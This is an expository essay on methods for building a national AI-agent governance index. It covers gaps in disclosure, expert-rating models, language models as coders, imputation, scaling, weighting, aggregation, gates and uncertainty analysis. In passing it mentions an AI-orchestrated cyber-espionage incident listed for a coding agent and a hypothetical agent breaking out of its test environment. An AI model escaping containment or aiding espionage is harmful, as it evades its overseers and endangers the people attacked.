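The AI Agent Index makes a similar distinction between "not scorable" and "absent". "None found" means the team found no public information, and "None" means it confirmed that the feature was absent. But the coders' instructions reserved "None found" for cases where the coder was confident that the information didn't exist, and offered "UNSURE" for the rest. An index needs a single definition, because a coder who has searched for ten minutes without success could reasonably pick either "None found" or "UNSURE".

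The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 safety fields. The share of safety fields left empty was 66 percent for agents that businesses build into their workflows, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat products. Some of the business vendors may give safety information only to customers. The developers of 25 of the 30 products disclose no results from internal safety tests, but some may have run tests and kept the results private.

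The scoring rule must specify how to treat these gaps. Suppose an index checks eight safeguards. Product A's developer documents three of them and acknowledges that one is missing, and a search finds nothing about the other four. Product B's developer documents five and acknowledges that three are missing.

| Treatment of "none found" | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as zero | 3 of 8 = 38 | 5 of 8 = 63 |
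| Counts as missing and drops out | 3 of 4 = 75 | 5 of 8 = 63 |
| Gives an interval | 38 to 88 | 63 |

Product B scores higher if undocumented safeguards count as zero, but Product A scores higher if they are excluded. The interval for A's score runs from the case where it has none of the four undocumented safeguards to the case where it has all of them, so the evidence doesn't show which product is safer.

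Scoring undisclosed fields as zero makes sense if the index measures disclosure, but not if it measures readiness. Dropping those fields from the score is worse, because it rewards secrecy. If A deleted the page where it admits to lacking a safeguard, its score would rise from 75 to 100.

The interval is the honest choice, but it can be wide. Its width equals the share of fields without information, so the business agents in the AI Agent Index would get intervals averaging 66 points. The consultants shouldn't publish a score for a product whose interval is that wide.

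The meaning of a gap also varies by field. An empty field for outside testing is a bad sign, but an empty field for known incidents may mean that the product is safe or that nobody has looked. The consultants have to decide how to treat gaps in each field before they see which products benefit.

### How V-Dem models its experts

Some questions, such as whether a regulator would take on a powerful company, can't be answered by coding documents. V-Dem, the democracy project based at the University of Gothenburg, has worked harder than almost anyone to get usable answers from experts. It aims for at least five experts on every question in every country, at least three of them nationals or permanent residents. A typical question asks how far a state respects freedom from political killings, on a scale from 0 (not respected) to 4 (fully respected).

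One expert's "somewhat respected" may be another's "mostly respected". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how the project corrects for this with an item response model, a type of model that researchers developed for educational tests. It assumes that each country has a true position, z, on a continuous scale, and that an expert perceives this position with some error. The expert then turns the perception into a rating using personal cut-off points, or thresholds, τ. The probability that an expert gives a country the rating k is:

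P(rating = k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

Here τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the expert's lower and upper thresholds for that rating, and σ is the typical size of the expert's errors. F is a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that an error falls below a given value.

Suppose a country's true position is 0.5. A strict expert gives the top rating only above 1.0, and a lenient one gives it above 0. If both experts' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation (σ) of 1, the strict expert gives the top rating with a probability of 31 percent and the lenient one with 69 percent. If both made smaller errors, with a σ of 0.5, the probabilities would be 16 and 84 percent. They would disagree more often because their standards differ. Averaging their ratings would mean treating this disagreement as uncertainty about the country.

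The model estimates the positions, thresholds and errors together from the ratings. It gives less weight to experts whose ratings match the estimated positions poorly. But most experts rate only one country, so a strict expert in a well-governed country can give the same ratings as a lenient expert in a badly governed one.

V-Dem uses two main methods to separate differences in experts' standards from real differences between countries. About 600 of its experts, or 12 percent, are bridge coders, who rate at least one additional country over a long period. Their ratings show how standards in one country compare with those in another. Experts also rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary countries. Everyone who rates a vignette has the same information, so differences in the ratings come mostly from differences in standards.

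Even this isn't enough to make all countries comparable. Pemstein and colleagues therefore start each country's estimate near the average of its raw ratings, and the model adjusts it where the evidence supports a change. When they used the conventional starting point, which is the same for every country, the model pulled the Netherlands towards the middle of the scale. The country's estimate for freedom from political killings fell in 2013 and 2014, the only period for which all the raters agreed that it was free of them.

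They also avoid counting one judgement many times. An expert can give a single rating to several decades, so the model treats any period in which no expert changed a rating as one observation. An annual index of agent governance would need a similar rule, because coders will be tempted to reuse last year's answers.

V-Dem has considered more than 30,000 candidates and recruited over 5,000 experts. The consultants can't match that, but they can use vignettes, which require few resources. Before rating any real country, every coder could rate an imaginary one whose consumer authority has suspended an agent once, nine weeks after the first complaint. If one coder calls this strong enforcement and another calls it weak, the consultants will need to rewrite the scale or adjust the ratings.

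Index builders should also avoid using local experts for some countries and foreign ones for others. V-Dem looked for personal characteristics that predict ratings, and the only consistent one was country of origin. Experts who rate their own country are harsher.

### Do gloomy experts produce gloomy scores?

V-Dem's model handles lasting differences between experts much better than a shared change of mood. If every expert became more pessimistic in the same year, the data would look as if the world had become worse.

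In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that expert bias may have distorted measures of democracy. They looked at indicators that don't depend on expert judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of global decline over the previous decade, although expert-based indices show one. They considered whether experts had become biased or leaders had turned to subtler methods that election results don't reveal. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out a major decline that only subjective judgement can detect.

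Critics replied that indices can disagree because they measure different ideas of democracy. This is fair, since an incumbent who has taken over the television stations may still win by a normal margin, but it doesn't show that the experts are unbiased.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested for this bias in 334 of V-Dem's experts. Of these, 88 percent believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country. To test whether global pessimism causes pessimism about one's own country, they asked a random half of the experts about global trends first. If it does, these experts should have judged their own country more harshly.

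On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means more decline, experts who got the changed question order averaged 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The difference could easily be chance, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.02. When the researchers asked about the quality of local restaurants, the same change lowered the average from 0.71 to 0.63, a statistically significant drop. The researchers conclude that experts can keep general pessimism out of their judgments on the subject they know.

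The experiment is good evidence against a large, immediate effect but weaker evidence against a slow one, because one survey question adds little pessimism for people who have read about democratic decline for a decade. The intervals for democracy and restaurants also overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that experts are less susceptible to pessimism on their own subject. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's 2024 experts took part, and some of the researchers built the model that V-Dem uses.

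Ratings of agent governance could be more vulnerable to coders' moods because news about agents moves quickly. A coder who has just read about an agent breaking out of its test environment may rate every regulator lower. The consultants should pair each expert rating with a count, such as the number of days a regulator took to respond to a known incident. If ratings fall everywhere in a year when the counts don't get worse, mood is a plausible explanation.

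### Language models as coders

A language model could read every agent law in the world at little cost. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 to rate 171 countries on 53 V-Dem indicators for 2023, using the exact wording of V-Dem's codebook. This cost less than €150, while they estimate that human coders would have cost several tens of thousands of euros.

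| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with V-Dem's scores | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Average difference from V-Dem's scores | 0.28 lower | 0.50 higher |
| Countries where the model's average differed in that direction | About 80% | 97% |

The correlations look respectable, but they don't measure systematic bias. GPT-4o was consistently more pessimistic than the experts, and Llama-3.1 was consistently more optimistic. Both models came close to the experts on countries where the experts agreed with each other, and differed most from them on the difficult countries, where help with coding is most needed. Averaging the two models reduced the difference to about 0.1, but this worked because their biases happened to point in opposite directions. Weidmann and colleagues note that nobody knows the direction or size of a model's bias in advance.

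Both models are old now, and they were answering from memory. Weidmann and colleagues sort coding tasks by whether the coder is given the material and how much interpretation the task requires. Checking whether a statute obliges agent providers to keep logs is easier than rating a country's democracy, because the coder has the text and the answer is in it. Weidmann and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models matched people at coding protest events from news reports. Language models should therefore code laws more accurately than they rate democracy, but we can't tell from the democracy results how large the difference is.

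The consultants can test a model's coding on their own documents by having two people and the model code the same 200 provisions separately. If the model's codes match each person's about as often as the two people's codes match each other, it can do the first pass on the rest. The consultants should also check whether its errors lean in one direction and whether it does worse on laws in less common languages. They would have to repeat the test whenever they switch to a new model, because otherwise a country's score could change just because the model did.

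People should still do the coding that depends on judgement about practice, because a model may have processed a ministry's press releases but have no information about its complaints office.

### Open countries leave more evidence

Every source that relies on published information has a visibility bias, because open countries and companies leave more evidence of both good practice and misuse. A country with free newspapers, active courts and a right of access to government documents will get credit for more of its good work, but it will also have more scandals on record.

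The *Global Index on Responsible AI* penalizes governments that misuse AI. The penalty covers seven categories, including biometric surveillance, social scoring, disinformation and discriminatory public services, and researchers can record one case in each. They found cases in 35 of the 135 countries. The penalty relies on publicly documented cases or credible reports, which, according to the index's methodology, may be harder to find where civil society is weak or the state restricts information.

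Suppose one government misuses AI in two of the seven ways, and journalists expose both. Another misuses it in five ways, but outsiders document only one. The first government gets the larger deduction, although the second does more harm. The second can also earn points by publicising its AI strategy and training courses. Secrecy about good practice lowers a score and secrecy about misuse raises it, but the two effects don't cancel out because governments advertise good practice and hide misuse.

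The same thing happens with companies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product in the AI Agent Index with information in all eight safety fields. One of those fields lists a known incident, an AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. An index that simply deducted points for incidents would penalise the best-documented product in the sample. Manus, another agent, had information in only one field, presumably the one for incidents, since it too has a known incident or reported security concern.

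Leaving out misuse would be a poor solution, because a government that spies on its citizens with AI shouldn't score well on responsible AI. Adjusting scores for press freedom would penalize countries for abuses that nobody has documented. The consultants could instead report misuse separately and note how freely journalists and researchers can investigate it. Where they can't investigate freely, the entry should read "not scorable" rather than "no cases".

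### Filling the gaps

Some gaps remain after every search, and many builders fill them by imputation, estimating missing values from other data. The Global Index on Responsible AI does this for 15 indicators taken from other organisations, such as measures of the rule of law and labour rights. It uses an earlier year of the same data if one is available. Otherwise it uses the average of countries in the same region and income group, and widens the region if there are too few countries.

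On average, these indicators cover 96.4 percent of the countries, but the gaps are concentrated in a few places. Palestine lacks eight of the 15 values, Kosovo seven, and Antigua and Barbuda and Hong Kong five each. More than half of this part of Palestine's score is therefore based on its neighbours' data.

Leaving a gap empty also amounts to guessing the missing value, and imputation at least makes the guess explicit. Suppose an index averages three indicators, and a country scores 30 and 50 on two of them but has no data for the third. The average of the known scores is 40, the same as if the missing score were 40. If similar countries average 70 on the third indicator, imputing that value raises the result to 50.

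An independent audit compared the ranks with and without imputation. Most countries barely moved, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda shifted by at least ten places out of 135, and Hong Kong, Oman and Ukraine by at least four. Oman and Ukraine are not among the countries with the most gaps, and Kosovo, which has seven, is not among those that moved furthest. The size of the shift depends on how much a country differs from the countries whose data fill its gaps. The auditors couldn't rule out that the results for Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda reflect the method more than actual conditions.

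The index fills gaps in external data with the average of a country's neighbours, but it gives a country zero for a component if its own researchers find no policy framework on that topic. The reason is that local researchers have actively searched for the document, but the zero is only as reliable as their search.

Filling gaps in agent governance data with estimates from similar countries would be a mistake. If the consultants knew nothing about redress in a rich European country and used the average for rich European countries, they would bring income back into the score after deciding to leave it out. The estimates would also be most wrong for the countries the ministry would learn most from, such as a poor one with an excellent complaints office. An interval from 0 to 100 for redress looks bad, but the ministry can use it to decide where to send someone to file a complaint.

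## How should indicators be scaled, weighted and combined?

Even with complete evidence, the consultants couldn't simply add up their indicators, because the units differ. One indicator might be the number of days an authority took to answer a test report about an agent, another the percentage of agents in local hospitals that staff can stop, and a third a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for the power to suspend a product. To get an overall score, the consultants have to put the indicators on a common scale (normalisation), weight them and choose a rule for combining them. These choices determine how much a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another.

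### Putting days and percentages on one scale

Four methods are common. In the formulas, x is a country's value on an indicator.

- **Min-max:** 100 × (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values in the sample.
- **Goalposts:** 100 × (x − lower) / (upper − lower), where the builders fix both limits in advance and give 0 or 100 to anything beyond them.
- **Z-score:** (x − mean) / standard deviation.
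- **Ranking:** 100 × (n − rank) / (n − 1), where n is the number of countries.

Builders reverse the scale for indicators where a low value is good, such as response time in days. Suppose five authorities take 3, 5, 8, 14 and 300 days to give a useful answer to a test report, and the consultants set goalposts at 0 and 30 days.

| Days to answer | Min-max | Goalposts | Z-score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
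| 3 | 100 | 90 | 0.54 | 100 |
| 5 | 99 | 83 | 0.52 | 75 |
| 8 | 98 | 73 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 14 | 96 | 53 | 0.44 | 25 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 |

With min-max, one very slow authority leaves the other four within four points of each other, so an answer in three days scores almost the same as one after two weeks. Z-scores bunch them just as tightly, because both methods only shift and stretch the numbers. Z-scores also have no fixed minimum. In a sample of 40, a single extreme country could land about six standard deviations from the mean, and that value would dominate its total. This is why the OECD's handbook warns that extreme values have a greater effect on a z-score index. Ranking removes the outlier's influence, but it counts the two-day gap between the fastest authorities as much as the 286-day gap between the slowest.

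Scoring with goalposts preserves the differences among the four working authorities. However, an answer after 31 days gets the same score as one after 300, and someone has to justify the 30-day limit. That justification can come from outside the data. For example, if a tax fine falls due after 30 days, a later answer doesn't help the shop owner whose agent filed the false return.

Goalposts, like the new scale of the Worldwide Governance Indicators, also keep a country's score from depending on which other countries are in the sample. If a sixth authority took 600 days, min-max scaling would raise the 300-day authority's score from 0 to 50, although it answers no faster. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) points out that z-scores have a similar problem over time, because the mean and standard deviation change from one edition to the next. Percentile bands, also common,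 can give the top 5 percent of countries full marks in a year when nearly every country did equally badly.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* scores its policy indicators against fixed limits, from 0 to the 22 points available, but scales the 15 indicators taken from other organisations between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring countries in the sample. Its average therefore combines a 100 for policy on redress, which a country gets by earning every point, with a 100 for the rule of law, which a country gets if no other in the sample did better. The consultants should use fixed limits throughout and write down what 0 and 100 mean for each indicator.

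### Where weights come from

Suppose the consultants do this, average the indicators within each of four functions, and get these scores for three countries.

| Country | Rules | Identity and records | Monitoring | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| C | 95 | 95 | 60 | 0 |

Most indices give their components equal weights. The OECD's handbook warns that this can disguise a lack of evidence for the weights, and that equal weights at one level can produce unequal ones at another. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, for example, the five dimensions count equally, AI policy makes up 60 percent of each, and the policy topics within a dimension share that portion equally. Gender equality, one of two policy topics under inclusion, therefore counts for 6 percent of the total; redress, one of four under trust and safety, counts for 3 percent; and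 fairness, one of five under ethics, counts for 2.4 percent. Gender equality gets two and a half times the weight of fairness, whether or not anyone judged it that much more important. The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources also counts for 3 percent, as much as its entire policy on redress for harm from AI.

Equal weights can also count the same thing twice. The handbook mentions an index of e-business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The correlation can't show whether this is double counting, because that depends on what the index is supposed to measure. If the consultants had one indicator for whether agents carry an ID and another for whether a register lists those IDs, they would have to ask whether a country could usefully have one without the other.

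Experts can set the weights instead, often by dividing 100 points among the components. According to the handbook, this works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because experts struggle to keep more in mind. In the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, experts weighted each pillar by its relevance and the reliability of its data. Lowering the weight is the wrong way to account for unreliable data. In agent governance, the data on redress are the worst, so weighting by data quality would give the least weight to redress for the people agents harm. An interval around the redress score would express the same doubt without making redress count for less.

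Statistical methods take the weights from the data. Principal components analysis finds the combination of indicators that captures the most variation between countries, and gives high weights to indicators that rise and fall together. Redress would probably get a low weight, as it would in the model behind the Worldwide Governance Indicators. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are also hard to explain. An index of product market regulation started with weights of this kind and later switched to a simpler, more transparent method.

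Data envelopment analysis, which index builders also call the "benefit of the doubt" approach, goes furthest in letting the data decide. It gives every country its own weights, the ones that make it look best:

score of country c = the largest possible sum of wᵢ × xᵢ for that country

The weights can't be negative, and no country in the sample may score above 100 when the same weights are applied to it. Supporters like this method because no government can complain that the weights ignore its priorities. Here, though, A would put all its weight on monitoring, where it leads with 70. B would do the same with redress and C with rules, so three very different countries would tie at 100.

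Builders can prevent this by restricting the weights, as *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* did when it combined 16 indicators for 393 places. If the consultants required redress to make up some fixed share of every country's score, C could not meet the requirement with a 0. But the restriction would then decide the result, and the consultants would again have to make a judgement about redress.

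### Why a weight is not the same as influence

A component's influence is how much it does to make the totals differ. Paruolo and colleagues measure it with a statistic that Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

Here y is the total, xᵢ is the component, V is variance, and E(y | xᵢ) is the average total among countries with a given value of xᵢ. Sᵢ is the share of the variation in totals that would disappear, on average, if every country had the same xᵢ. If the relationship is a straight line, Sᵢ is the squared correlation between xᵢ and y.

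In one example, a dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each with a third of the weight. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 78 percent of the variation in totals, and teaching and administration for 11 percent each. The dean can rescale the scores so that all three have the same variance. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each then accounts for 66 percent of the variation, and publications for 23 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 because correlated components share variation. A researcher could reasonably complain that research counts for too little, although the formula still gives it a third of the weight.

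The same thing could happen to redress. Suppose scores for the four functions vary equally across countries, and rules, identity and monitoring correlate at 0.7 with each other but not at all with redress. If each function had 25 percent of the weight, the three correlated functions would each have an influence of 70 percent and redress 12 percent. To give all four equal influence, the consultants would have to raise the weight of redress to 44 percent and cut the others to about 19 percent each.

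Paruolo and colleagues found gaps like this between weight and influence in well-known indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11 percent and income 33 percent, but their influence was almost the same, at 81 and 84 percent. All four components ranked countries in much the same way, which made the weights "little more than cosmetic". The Index of African Governance gave five pillars 20 percent each, but the pillar for the rule of law had an influence of 76 percent and the others between 50 and 63. In the Sustainable Society Index, two pillars with equal weights had influences of about two-thirds and less than a tenth, because some of the index's pillars were negatively correlated.

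Adjusting the weights often can't give each component its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would be needed to do so in five indices, and four of them required at least one negative weight. A country would then have lost points for doing better on something the index was supposed to reward.

*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) offers three tools for examining these effects. The first is the same measure of influence, which builders can calculate as soon as they have scores. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, fairness and environmental impact have equal weights in the same dimension, but fairness correlates with the dimension's score at 0.93 and environmental impact at 0.70. Squaring these correlations gives influences of about 86 and 49 percent. The index's auditors suggested that its team could have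 moved some weight from fairness to environmental impact, but the team kept equal weights because they were simpler to explain.

That choice was defensible, because equal influence isn't always a good goal. If no country had any redress for harm from agents, redress would have no influence on the ranking at any weight, and this would reflect real conditions rather than a flaw in the index. Raising its weight to 44 percent would also let one point of redress make up for 2.4 points of monitoring, a trade-off the consultants may not accept. They should publish each function's weight and influence side by side and explain any large gap, instead of adjusting the weights until the two match.

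### Weights as exchange rates

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) shows that, in a weighted average, the amount of one indicator needed to make up for losing a point on another depends only on the ratio of their weights. However, index builders usually choose weights to express how important each indicator is. *Step 5*, Kovacic's training slides on composite indicators from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists both trade-offs and importance as meanings of weights.

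The difference matters because the scale determines how much improvement on one indicator offsets a decline on another. Suppose the consultants give equal weights to the days an authority takes to answer and the percentage of agents that staff can stop. With goalposts at 0 and 30 days, ten points on the first indicator equal three days. A country can therefore let the share of agents that staff can stop fall by ten percentage points and keep its total by answering three days sooner. With min-max scaling over the five authorities above, it would have to answer about 30 days sooner. The weights are equal in both cases, and the experts who set them may never have noticed that they had accepted either trade-off.

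Munda and Nardo conclude that the only consistent way to set weights for an average is to ask about these trade-offs directly. The consultants would ask how many days sooner an authority must answer to make up for a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of agents that nobody can stop. Eight functions would need seven such questions. Munda and Nardo acknowledge that this is difficult and that it assumes exact scores, which nobody has for agents. The method is still worth trying with a few experts, because some may answer that no number of days would be enough, in which case the consultants shouldn't use an average.

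### Three countries and five rules

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄)^(1/4)

Together with the other rules explained below, they give the three countries very different results.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65 | 62 | 62.5 | A, C, B |
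| Geometric mean | 56.3 | 62 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Geometric mean, with 50 added before and subtracted after | 61.2 | 62 | 53.7 | B, A, C |
| Pairwise contests (1 for a win, ½ for a tie) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | A, C, B |
| Minimum of 40 on every function | Fails | Passes | Fails | Only B passes |

The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, meaning a point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else. C therefore ranks above B, which is decent at everything, even though C offers nothing to people harmed by agents.

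The geometric mean makes it harder to offset a weak score with strong ones. If A raised redress from 20 to 30, its geometric mean would rise by 6 points, while raising rules from 90 to 100 would add only 1.5. Either change would raise the arithmetic mean by 2.5 points. The geometric mean would therefore give a government that cared about its score a much stronger reason to set up a complaints office. The Human Development Index switched to the geometric mean in 2010 so that a high score in one dimension would no longer fully offset a low score in another.

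Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric mean can also have a large effect on an individual country. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could become sentient. It used an arithmetic mean and then recomputed the results with a geometric one. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, but Italy fell from 24th to 29th. Italy and Thailand had practically tied at about 23.8 under the arithmetic mean, but with Rost's weights the geometric mean gives Italy about 16 and Thailand about 19, because Italy scored only 5 on two of the six categories.

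But with a geometric mean, the relative value of the indicators varies from country to country, sometimes absurdly. For A, one point of redress raises the index as much as 3.5 points of monitoring, because its monitoring score is 3.5 times its redress score. For B, a point of either has the same effect. *Aggregating the Human Development Index* recounts the economist Martin Ravallion's objection that the HDI implied a value for an extra year of life of $0.51 in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries.

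It also handles zeros badly. C's total is 0 because one of its scores is 0, despite its excellent record-keeping. That may be too harsh even if the zero is correct, and it would be a serious error if a coder had failed to find the complaints office. Min-max scaling makes this worse because it always gives the lowest scorer on each indicator a zero, and z-scores can't be used because about half of them are usually negative.

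One remedy is to add a constant to each score before multiplying and subtract it afterwards. The auditors of the Global Index on Responsible AI added 50 when they tested how a geometric mean would change its ranking. Adding 50 here raises C's score to 53.7, close to A and B, although C still has no redress. Adding 1 instead would give C about 26. The constant therefore determines how much a missing function lowers the score, and few readers would notice it in a technical annex.

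Outranking methods avoid exchange rates by comparing countries two at a time. For each pair, the country that does better on a function wins that function's weight. Country A beats country B on three of the four functions, and country C ties with each of them, two functions to two. Munda and Nardo argue that index builders who want weights to express importance must use such methods, which go back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet.

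The drawback of this method is that it ignores the size of differences. B leads C by 62 to 60 on monitoring and by 62 to 0 on redress, and each lead counts as one function won. This is why C ranks ahead of B here, even though the method's supporters call it non-compensatory. The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. Giving redress 40 percent and the other functions 20 percent each would put A first, B second and C last.

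Pairwise contests can also produce a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so none of the three is first. One solution is to score every possible ranking by how well it agrees with the contests and keep the best one. Three countries have only six possible rankings, but 40 countries have more than 10⁴⁷, which is why the OECD's handbook warns about the amount of computation required.

### Gates

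A gate, or minimum score, is the most direct way to express the view that nothing makes up for a missing function. With a minimum of 40 on every function, only B passes. A fails because of its 20 for redress and C because of its 0. The consultants could withhold the totals of countries that fail, or cap them at some level, as the ProofAgent Index does. A gate is also easier to explain to a minister than a formula with a fourth root.

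The weakness of a minimum score is that it separates countries with nearly the same result. If the minimum for redress is 40, a country with 39 fails and one with 41 passes, although the evidence can rarely tell them apart. If a country's redress score could be anywhere from 35 to 55, the consultants should report that they don't know whether it passes. They should also define the minimum in words, for example that a person harmed by an agent can file a complaint for free and get a decision. A government that falls short can then see what to fix, such as the lack of any body that accepts complaints, which it couldn't learn from a score below 40.

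Gates don't reward improvement above the minimum, and each additional gate makes it harder to pass. If all 40 countries failed on redress, the gate wouldn't help the ministry choose which one to learn from. The consultants should use few gates and keep the scores for each function alongside them. Redress and interruption are the best candidates, because better documentation can't make up for a country's inability to stop a faulty agent or compensate its victims.

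### The Global Index's weights and misuse penalty

The Global Index on Responsible AI takes a weighted arithmetic mean of its three pillars, giving 60 percent to AI policy, 10 percent to civil society engagement and 30 percent to enabling conditions, such as the rule of law and cybersecurity. Its developers regard government policy as the main driver of responsible AI and the other pillars as support. They gave civil society a low weight because its effect on policy is indirect and the data on it vary in quality.

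Under these weights, one point of policy makes up for two points of enabling conditions or six of civil society engagement. A country with perfect enabling conditions but no AI policy and no civil society engagement would score 30, the same as a country with 50 for policy and nothing else. But if enabling conditions matter because they help policies work, as the builders argue, they shouldn't replace policies. The first edition used enabling conditions as coefficients that adjusted the other scores, which fitted that argument better, though the new approach is easier to interpret.

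The index applies the misuse penalty last. It multiplies a country's total by 0.96 if researchers documented one case of its government using AI in an unacceptable way, such as social scoring. The multiplier is 0.93 for two cases, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. According to the methodology's main text, the penalty ensures that "governance failures are not offset by stronger performance elsewhere".

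That claim is wrong. A country with 70 points and four documented cases ends up with 63, ahead of a country with 62 points and no cases. Any country can fully offset the largest penalty by scoring 11 percent higher on everything else.

Smaller penalties are even easier to offset. Suppose two countries have 60 points each, and a penalty for a documented case of mass biometric surveillance lowers one of them to 57.6. If that country had no initiatives on gender equality or children's rights and then launched three on each, it would gain 27 points on each topic. Its total before the penalty would rise to 63.3 and its final score to 60.7, putting it ahead of the other country even if all six initiatives were workshops.

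The penalty also shrinks with each additional case. The first case deducts 4 percent, the second 3, the third 2, the fourth 1, and any further cases nothing. The technical annex makes the more modest claim that misuse is "not fully offset", but even this is true only in the sense that the deduction always lowers a country's score.

A mild penalty is reasonable because a harsh one would fall hardest on the open countries where misuse comes to light. But with a mild penalty, the builders should drop the claim that other strengths can't offset misuse. The mild penalty also contrasts awkwardly with their public message. *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's announcement of the 2026 edition, lists governments' failure to prevent misuse among its main findings.

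If the builders wanted to stop countries from offsetting misuse, they would need a gate, such as withholding the total score of any government with a confirmed case until it ended the practice. A gate would need stronger evidence than a 4 percent deduction does, such as a court ruling or an official admission, and the government should have a chance to reply. If the builders reported misuse separately, they would not have to decide how many workshops offset it.

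### A profile or a total

The example of the three countries is also an argument for publishing no total. Depending on the rule, A or B comes first and B or C comes last, even though nobody disputes the underlying scores. A ranking would therefore reflect the consultants' choice of rule more than the countries themselves. A profile, which shows the four scores side by side, avoids this problem. It also lets a consumer authority look at redress and a security agency at monitoring, without either having to accept the other's priorities.

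A profile is also more useful to a government that wants to improve. If A's total rose from 65 to 67, nobody could tell from that alone whether A had started compensating people or passed another law. A rise in its redress score would show that it had started compensating people.

The best reply is that users will calculate a total anyway. Economists often average the six Worldwide Governance Indicators, although their creators refuse to. A journalist with four scores between 0 and 100 will do the same, almost certainly using an arithmetic mean with equal weights. Of the rules above, that one penalizes C least for its missing redress. If the consultants refused to choose a rule, they would in practice be choosing that one, without the warnings they could have attached.

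This is a serious argument, but it assumes that an official total would do no more harm than an unofficial one. A newspaper's average rarely decides anything, while the consultants' official total could end up in a lender's credit model or a donor's eligibility rules, as the Worldwide Governance Indicators did. Using letter grades, such as the World Internet Conference's tiers, wouldn't prevent averaging either, since universities routinely average letter grades.

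A better compromise is to publish the profile with the gates and let users combine the scores themselves. The OECD's Better Life Index already lets people rate the importance of different dimensions of life. A similar tool for agent governance could let a minister set the weights and see how the ranking changes, but it should not produce a total for a country that fails a gate. Anyone could still average C's four scores by hand and get 62.5, but they would have to explain why they had given a total to a country that the consultants list as having no way to compensate people harmed by agents.

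## How much precision can a score or a rank claim?

Even if the consultants publish no overall total, readers will compare the numbers they do publish, and most will assume that a 65 is better than a 62. But in the three-country example, country A led country B by three points with an arithmetic mean and trailed by almost six with a geometric mean, and the consultants could have defended either formula.

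Uncertainty analysis recomputes an index under many defensible choices to see how far scores and ranks move. Sensitivity analysis finds which choices cause the movement. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposes that builders use both during construction, when they can still act on the results.

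### Recomputing the index

The consultants first list the choices they made, including which indicators to include, how to fill gaps in the data, and how to scale, weight and combine the indicators. Paruolo and colleagues call the approach "invasive" because builders have to model every source of uncertainty explicitly. For an agent index, the list should also include how the indicators were coded. If two coders disagreed about whether a regulator can suspend a foreign product, the analysis should include both answers.

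Next, they list the alternatives for each choice. An alternative is defensible if someone who shares their definition of readiness could reasonably have picked it. For example, they could defend giving rules 40 percent of the weight, but not adding telephone lines to the index.

Builders then combine the alternatives. Three scaling methods, four sets of weights, two kinds of mean and two ways of filling gaps make 48 versions of the index. Because weights can take any value, builders often draw them at random thousands of times instead of using a few fixed sets. Each run produces a score and a rank for every country. A country's rank interval is the range of ranks it takes across the runs, although builders often leave out the most extreme results.

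A small version has two choices. The weights are either equal or set at 40 percent for rules and 20 percent for each of the other functions, and the mean is either arithmetic or geometric.

| Weights | Mean | A | B | C | Order | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Arithmetic | 65 | 62 | 62.5 | A, C, B | +3.0 |
| Equal | Geometric | 56.3 | 62 | 0 | B, A, C | −5.7 |
| 40 percent on rules | Arithmetic | 70 | 62 | 69 | A, C, B | +8.0 |
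| 40 percent on rules | Geometric | 61.9 | 62 | 0 | B, A, C | −0.1 |

A's rank interval is 1 to 2, C's is 2 to 3, and B's is 1 to 3. B can rank first or last even though it scores 62 on every function and therefore in every run. A country's rank can be very uncertain even when its score isn't, because the rank also depends on the other countries' scores.

Suppose each run draws the weight on rules uniformly from 15 to 40 percent and splits the rest equally among the other three functions. Half the runs use the arithmetic mean and half use the geometric mean. With the arithmetic mean, A beats B whenever rules get more than 16 percent of the weight. With the geometric mean, A never wins, because the weight on rules would have to be just over 40 percent. Overall, A beats B in about 48 percent of the runs.

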